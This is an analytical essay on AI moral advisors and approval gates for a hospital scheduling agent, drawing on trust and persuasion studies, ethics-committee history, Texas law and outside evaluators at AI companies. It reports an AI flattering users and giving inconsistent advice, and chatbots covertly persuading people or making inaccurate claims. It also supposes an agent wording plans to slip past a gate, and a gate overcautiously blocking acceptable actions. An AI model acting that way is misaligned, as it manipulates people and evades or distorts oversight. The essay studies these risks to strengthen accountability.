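People rate AI's moral advice highly once they have read it. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, lay people, business students and a small panel of scholars and clergy found GPT-4's advice about as useful as a newspaper columnist's. Before seeing any advice, people said they would rather consult a human expert 73% of the time. After reading both answers, they preferred the human's 53% of the time when the sources were labelled and 46% of the time when the labels were hidden. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*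 (Dillion and colleagues, 2025) found that people rated GPT-4o's advice above the columnist's, including for trustworthiness and correctness.

These ratings measure how good the advice seems. The raters had no answer key, and a letter to a newspaper column already contains the facts its writer thinks matter. If an advisor approved the reordering of the waiting list in clear and considerate prose but never mentioned transport, a rater who also didn't know about the transport could not mark the advice down for leaving it out. A better test would show raters two equally polished reports with opposite conclusions, where one report had missed a decisive fact. If both got high marks, the ratings would mainly measure the quality of the writing.

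People can also rate an advisor highly because it agrees with them. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people decide how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with GPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Participants rated the model as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors. But the model affirmed what the person was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for humans, and it never openly challenged anyone. The more an advisor agreed with people, the less manipulative they thought it was. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave everything to charity all 20 times, but the donations it suggested in conversation averaged about £37.

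Distrust can mislead people just as badly. Myers and Everett (2025) ran four studies with 2,604 people in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*. Participants trusted AI advisors less than human ones, and they particularly distrusted advisors who gave utilitarian advice, whether human or AI. Even participants who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with the AI more often in future than with a human advisor. A manager with these attitudes might dismiss the utilitarian paragraph before reading its argument. Doing so would lead her to the right decision about the waiting list, but for a bad reason, and in another case it could deprive many patients of treatment.

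Trust also depends on what the AI is asked to do. In five studies, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, found that people viewed AI more favourably than humans for upholding moral rules set by someone else, because they assumed it had no ulterior motives. A gate that enforces the hospital's published rules might therefore meet less resistance than its critics expect. But people are warier of letting an AI act for them than of consulting one. In the study by Park and colleagues, participants rejected every advisor in 12% of choices when choosing one to consult, and in 38% when the advisor would act on their behalf.

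### One conversation and eight weeks

People can trust an advisor without changing their decisions because of it. Maier and colleagues found no significant differences in donations, which averaged £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. The study was too small to rule out that the model reduced donations by about £10, but despite the high ratings, there was no large change in behaviour.

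An AI that tries to persuade people has much more effect. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. Championship-level debaters, who had prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses, moved opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated. AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus, and the AI raised donations by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

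The AI's advantage seems to come from making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 and only tied with the debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people were almost completely unable to tell when a partner's claims were often false. These findings are a good reason to keep framework reports short. Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline does little to protect a hospital, because a manager may approve a proposal within minutes of reading about it.

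Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot to test its influence in ordinary use. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, support for a specific basic-income proposal had shifted by about 1 percentage point, which could be chance. Another group used a normal chatbot for the eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which shifted support by 21 points.

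Opportunities for covert persuasion were rare. Forty percent of the covert group never encountered the topic, and the group averaged only two or three relevant conversations in eight weeks. If people who never encountered it were unaffected, the effect on the others was about 0.06 standard deviations, still far below the 0.36 from the open conversation. But a slanted framework report would always have an opportunity to persuade, because it is about the decision the manager is making. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes a more similar case, in which 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their judgements. Their judgements shifted without their noticing, and the shift was larger two weeks later. The sample is small, and the growth conflicts with the decay that Hackenburg and colleagues found, so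 the hospital should not rely on either pattern.

### Deference and disregard in the records

A manager may defer to the report or disregard it, and the hospital needs to be able to detect both. The override rate, the share of objections after which she goes ahead anyway, is weak evidence of either by itself. If only one objection in ten points to a real problem, as in the earlier example with a two-of-five rule, a manager who judged perfectly would override 90% of objections, and one who never opened a report might do the same.

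The hospital could learn more by planting test cases with known flaws, making sure that the advisor's objection is sound in some and unsound in others. Software would stop these cases before they affected any patient. Suppose a manager sees 20 sound and 20 unsound objections. If she accepts 18 of each, she is deferring to the advisor, and if she overrides 18 of each, she is disregarding its report. Her override rate would be 10% or 90%, but either way it would be the same for sound and unsound objections, so she is not telling them apart. If she accepts 18 of the sound objections and only 5 of the unsound ones, she is using her own judgement.

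| | Judging | Deferring | Disregarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound objections | Usually accepts | Usually accepts | Usually overrides |
| Unsound objections | Usually overrides | Usually accepts | Usually overrides |
| Written reasons | Answer the argument or add new facts | Repeat the report's wording | Use the same stock sentence each time |
| Time on the report | Longer for hard cases | Often similar for every case | Often a few seconds |

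The test cases should also include mistaken approvals, because deferring to one would have let the reordering through. Written reasons and reading times are weaker evidence. A manager can have a chatbot write her reasons, and she may leave a report open while she is at lunch. Very short reading times are more informative, because nobody can read 600 words in ten seconds.

Deferring to the advisor and ignoring it need different remedies. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) lists two that researchers have tried against deference, which are delaying the AI's recommendation and asking people to decide for themselves first. Neither would help much with a manager who ignores the reports. She needs fewer false alarms and probably a requirement to respond. In Choi's pilot, ten people were free to use AI. Seven of them later described what they had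 done, and six of those seven had not used it.

### An experiment on thinking and reassurance

The open question about several frameworks is whether they make people think harder or only feel that someone has considered the matter properly. Researchers could give hospital managers a series of proposals, half of them sound and half with a serious flaw. The fact that exposes the flaw would be in a folder of patients' messages, which managers could open but which no report mentioned. Each manager would receive one of four kinds of material:

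- the facts of the proposal alone
- the facts and a single recommendation with reasons
- the facts and verdicts under five frameworks
- the facts and the same five sets of considerations without any verdicts

The three kinds of report would have the same length and number of claims, because volume alone can persuade people. Managers would record their decision and their confidence in it before and after reading, and the software would record whether they opened the messages.

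If the five verdicts made managers think, more of them would open the folder, and they would get better at telling flawed proposals from sound ones. If the verdicts only reassured them, they would become more confident about both kinds of proposal without making better decisions. Detecting an increase from 30% to 40% in the share who open the folder would take about 360 managers per group at the usual significance level and power. The last group would show whether the verdicts help or whether managers do better with the considerations alone. Repeating the test after a few months of use would also be worthwhile, because managers will probably pay less attention to the hundredth report than to the first.

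## Who answers for advice and for a veto

A manager who spends ten seconds reading the advisor's hundredth report may approve a plan that harms somebody. If a patient without transport gets sicker at the end of the waiting list and asks for an explanation, the manager can blame the advisor, the hospital can blame the manager, and the company that built the model can blame the hospital's instructions. Hospitals have had fifty years to settle who answers for advice from human ethics committees, and their arrangements still have gaps.

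### Advice that nobody has to follow

American ethics committees spread after the case of Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman who had permanently lost consciousness and whose father wanted doctors to remove her ventilator. In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that doctors could do so without legal liability if they saw no reasonable possibility that she would regain awareness and a hospital ethics committee agreed. Moreno, in *What is a Clinical Ethicist?*, recalls that the court seemed to endorse committees as an alternative to litigation. Gasparetto and colleagues recount that in 1983 the President's Commission gave committees only a non-binding role. A committee's agreement could therefore help protect doctors from lawsuits, but the committee had no power to stop them.

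It was less clear what the ethicists themselves should answer for. Weise and Daly, in *Exploring Accountability of Clinical Ethics Consultants*, point out that there was little writing on consultants' accountability for what happens to patients after their advice. They propose a scale of "internally motivated" accountability, which consultants accept without anyone imposing it. It runs from restricted to unbounded, and they recommend a balance. A consultant at the restricted end might write a careful note and consider her work finished, while one at the unbounded end might blame herself for every bad outcome. A balanced consultant might go back after two days to check that the doctors had understood her note, and admit any mistake in it, but leave the treatment decision to the doctors.

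A hospital could program an AI advisor to check back in the same way. But a model faces no consequences, so the pressure to get things right has to come from rules that bind people.

The profession also has a code of ethics, under which consultants should manage conflicts of interest. Gasparetto and colleagues describe its rule for a consultant who morally objects to a procedure, such as assisted reproduction. She should try to pass the case to a colleague and, if she can't, put professional standards before her personal values. The conflict with her employer is harder to manage, because the hospital pays her to examine its decisions. Moreno recalls a hospital that hired him as a consultant and made clear that he should stay out of end-of-life matters. He thinks that publicly exposing an employer could end an ethicist's career, and he sees a good argument for giving ethicists some form of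 tenure.

*Ethicists Can Counter Clinicians’ Perceptions of Consults as Unhelpful* (Kusterbeck, 2025) reports on interviews with 113 clinicians at three academic medical centres. Some found ethics committees unhelpful, partly because nobody could enforce the advice. If a committee supported a do-not-resuscitate order, a clinician could still ignore the order and attempt resuscitation. Some also thought committees cared more about protecting the hospital from liability than about ethics. Giving committees more power would address the first complaint but make the second more serious.

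Relias Media's *Ethicists’ recommendations aren’t always accepted* describes a doctor who wanted such an order for a dying patient whose family refused. The ethics team spent many hours on the case and supported the doctor, who then decided not to write the order. In the same article, the bioethicist Kayhan Parsi says that doctors who depart from ethics advice need a very good reason and should put it in the record. Ethicists' notes normally go there too, according to Kusterbeck, so a later reader can compare the advice with the doctor's reason for not following it.

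### A Texas committee whose view can bind

The Texas Advance Directives Act of 1999 gives a committee's view much more force. It lets a hospital withdraw life support against a family's wishes if its ethics or medical committee agrees with the doctor. Since lawmakers amended the Act in 2023, the procedure has worked roughly like this:

1. A doctor refuses to follow a treatment decision, typically a family's request to continue life support.
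2. The hospital gives the family written notice at least seven days before the committee meets. The old minimum was 48 hours, according to the Texas Hospital Association.
3. The committee reviews the refusal at a meeting the family may attend. As the Texas Legislature's *C.S.H.B. No. 3162*, a draft of the amendments, spells out, the treating doctor may not sit on the committee and life-sustaining treatment continues during the review.
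4. If the committee agrees with the doctor, the family receives a written explanation and has 25 days, up from ten, to find another hospital that will continue the treatment. After that, the first hospital may stop.

Doctors and hospitals that follow the procedure have legal protection, and the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 3162* (2023) extended that protection to staff who take part in certain medical procedures under the new rules.

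The amendments followed years of complaints, and the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis C.S.H.B. 3162* reports that virtually everyone with a stake in end-of-life decisions had expressed frustration with the law. The Texas Medical Association's *'Fighting Our Best'* describes a dozen meetings of three to five hours each, which included Texas Right to Life and Protect TX Fragile Kids. The Texas Hospital Association's *HB 3162 Explainer* (2023) lists two further limits. The procedure now covers only patients who cannot make or communicate decisions, and the committee must consider the patient's well-being without judging the patient's quality of life. A utilitarian would find the second limit hard to respect, since quality of life is a large part of what utilitarianism counts. If lawmakers set similar limits for an AI gate, its designers might have to exclude some of the reasons its frameworks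 supply.

Critics object that the Texas procedure falls short of due process, the legal requirement of a fair procedure before someone loses a basic right. The committee's members usually work for the hospital. A court can give the family more time to find another hospital, but the Act does not require it to decide whether the committee was right. In 2020 a Texas appeals court found that the mother of a young girl known as T.L. would probably win a due-process claim, and the hospital had to keep treating her daughter while the case continued. The girl went home in 2022.

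Defenders reply that doctors should not have to give treatment they believe only hurts a dying patient, that courts are slow and lack medical knowledge, and that the family can look for another hospital willing to give the treatment. These are good reasons to let a doctor withdraw from the case, but weaker reasons to let the hospital judge its own doctor's refusal. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* distinguishes three ways to settle such disputes: following the patient's wishes, following them within reasonable limits, and focusing on a fair process. Texas relies mostly on process, so any bias in the committee undermines the main justification for its power. A bill in the Texas Legislature (2021) proposed that hospitals adopt policies to prevent financial and professional conflicts of interest in these reviews.

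Hospitals rarely seem to use the procedure. Texas Health and Human Services' *Medical Ethics Committee Reporting* (2025) says that the state received no case reports between 1 September 2023, when the amendments took effect, and the end of that year. This is weak evidence, because hospitals have 180 days to report a case and the earliest deadline under the new rules fell in late February 2024. But *Texas Advance Directives Act* (2026), a post on a medical futility blog, says that the most recent state report also shows almost no use of the procedure. It suggests that hospitals may be settling disputes by talking, families may be giving in because they expect to lose, doctors may be giving in to avoid a cumbersome process and bad publicity, or hospitals may not be reporting properly.

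If families are giving in, the committee's power affects cases that never reach it. An AI gate could have the same hidden influence. If it blocks three plans a year, the agent may be well behaved, or it may have learned to word its plans to get them approved.

For a decision to bind a family, Texas eventually required written notice, a meeting the family can attend, an explanation, time to go elsewhere or to court, and an identifiable decision-making body. A gate that blocks an action in one second provides none of these. The hospital could not sensibly give seven days' notice of every appointment change, but it could apply most of the requirements to the gate's rules by publishing them, hearing from patients and staff before switching the gate on, and naming the committee responsible. Anyone affected by a particular block would also need a quick way to reach a person who could lift it.

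### Finding the person responsible

A Texas family at least has a doctor and a committee to question. When the advisor is a model, the relevant decisions belong to people who may never meet. The developer trains the model and updates it. The hospital decides which records it can read and what happens to its verdicts, someone chooses the frameworks, and someone signs the decision. Even if sceptics are right that a model cannot be responsible for anything, all of these people can. Who should answer first depends on what went wrong:

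| What went wrong | Who should answer first |
|---|---|
| The advisor never received the decisive fact | The hospital, which controls the advisor's access to records |
| The advisor had the facts but reasoned badly | The developer, if it had said the model could do this; otherwise whoever at the hospital vouched for it |
| An update changed the verdicts | The developer, if it gave no warning; the hospital, if it ignored one |
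| The list of frameworks or the combining rule hid a serious objection | The people who chose them |
| The manager dismissed a sound objection | The manager, unless the hospital gave her no time to read it |

The choice of frameworks is the decision most likely to have no one responsible for it. It may come from a default prompt that an engineer wrote quickly and nobody at the hospital has read. The hospital should therefore formally adopt the list of frameworks and record who approved it and when, even if it accepts the developer's default.

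When an action the advisor approved causes harm, there is usually an injured patient who wants to know why. In an advisory design, the manager answers first because she made the decision. A favourable report should help her defence only if she had good reason to trust the advisor on that kind of case. In a veto design, there may be no manager to ask, because the agent proposed the reordering at night and the list changed when the gate did not block it. The hospital must then answer for treating the absence of an objection as permission. A favourable verdict should not give the hospital the kind of legal protection that the Quinlan ruling attached to a committee's agreement, because any hospital could then gain immunity by buying an advisor.

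A good action that the gate blocked is much harder to trace. Suppose the scheduling agent proposes moving a suspected cancer patient's appointment three weeks earlier, and the gate blocks this because four other people would wait longer. The patient never learns of the proposal, so she has no reason to complain. In the earlier example with five frameworks, a gate that blocked an action whenever any framework objected stopped 4,054 acceptable actions a year. If one in a hundred of those blocks harmed someone, about 40 people a year would be worse off without knowing it.

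People will blame whoever sets the gate's threshold for harm that the gate let through, but rarely for harm that it caused by blocking an action, so that person will be tempted to make the gate stricter. To counter this, the hospital could put a named person in charge of blocked actions, with a deadline for reviewing each one and a duty to publish how many were acceptable. The hospital also has to decide what happens during each review, and one default will not suit every kind of action. Texas keeps patients on life support during the review because death is irreversible, but delaying an urgent appointment can be unsafe.

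If the AI only advises, the manager might drop a good plan because of a mistaken objection. She still answers for that decision, and the patient can challenge her written reasons.

### Outside evaluators in AI companies

In late 2026, two AI companies began bringing outside evaluators into their offices. The evaluators' role resembles an advisor's, since they can publish their findings but have little other power. Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the six METR employees can publish without a company veto. EconoTimes adds in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that Anthropic can still require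 redactions of certain sensitive findings.

Redactions that sound narrow can remove important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions, and describe which important evidence it had to leave out. When a UK parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide the missing material because it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

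Anthropic had more control over an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It could veto publication, but it redacted nothing. However, the reviewers had read only one internal report. METR's deeper access probably gave it better evidence but also more material that the company wanted to keep secret, so a review's formal terms are a poor guide to how much the public will learn.

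OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for redactions and delays. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest terms. OpenAI approves the staff and decides what they may see during the six-week pilot. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will report which of its access requests OpenAI declined. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

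Under the terms of Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the evaluators may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further terms, which bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. They also allow Apollo to publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

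Critics doubt that these arrangements provide much oversight. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups. Before Anthropic published its terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and is socially too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for this work, but it relies on companies for access to models.

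Even so, these evaluators are far more independent than an advisor that a hospital sets up to check its own agents. The hospital chooses the model, writes its instructions, picks the frameworks and decides which records it can open. If an administrator deletes the paragraph about transport from the report, the advisor cannot tell the public, whereas METR could. The hospital could easily copy some of the evaluators' terms. It could log any information the advisor requested but did not get, as Transluce plans to do for its own requests. It could also send the full reports, and every change to the advisor's instructions, to an outside body that is free to publish a warning if something important is missing.

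### The minimum record

Neither design can be answerable if nobody can reconstruct what happened. For the waiting list, a usable record would contain at least the following:

- Who asked: the scheduling agent submitted the plan at 2:14 a.m., and a named clinic manager was responsible for the agent.
- What the advisor was told: the exact description of the plan, the records the advisor could open, and any questions that went unanswered.
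- What the advisor said: the five verdicts with their reasons, along with the version of the model, its instructions and any rule for combining the verdicts.
- Who overrode it and why: the name of the person, the decision and the reasons in that person's own words. If nobody overrode the advisor, the record should name whoever accepted its verdict.

A gate's record would also show how long it held the action and who released it. An investigator could use these entries to see whether the advisor had information about the missing transport. If it did and objected, the manager has to explain why she went ahead, but if it never had the information, the hospital has to explain why it was missing.

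A detailed record can still omit the decision. Under the Texas Health & Safety Code's *Reporting Requirements Regarding Ethics or Medical Committee Processes*, hospitals report how many days passed before the committee met, whether the patient was transferred or died, and the patient's age group, sex, race and insurance. They do not have to report what the committee decided or why. The law also bars anyone from using the reports as evidence against a doctor or hospital in court, or for disciplinary action. The data could show that the process is used more often for uninsured patients, but they would not help a family challenge one decision.

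A hospital using an AI advisor should let affected patients see the part of the record that concerns them, and should store the record where neither the agent nor the manager can edit it. Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require organisations to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. That may be too short for a waiting list, because a patient who drops to the end in March may not find out until winter. The hospital should keep the record for at least as long as she can bring a complaint.
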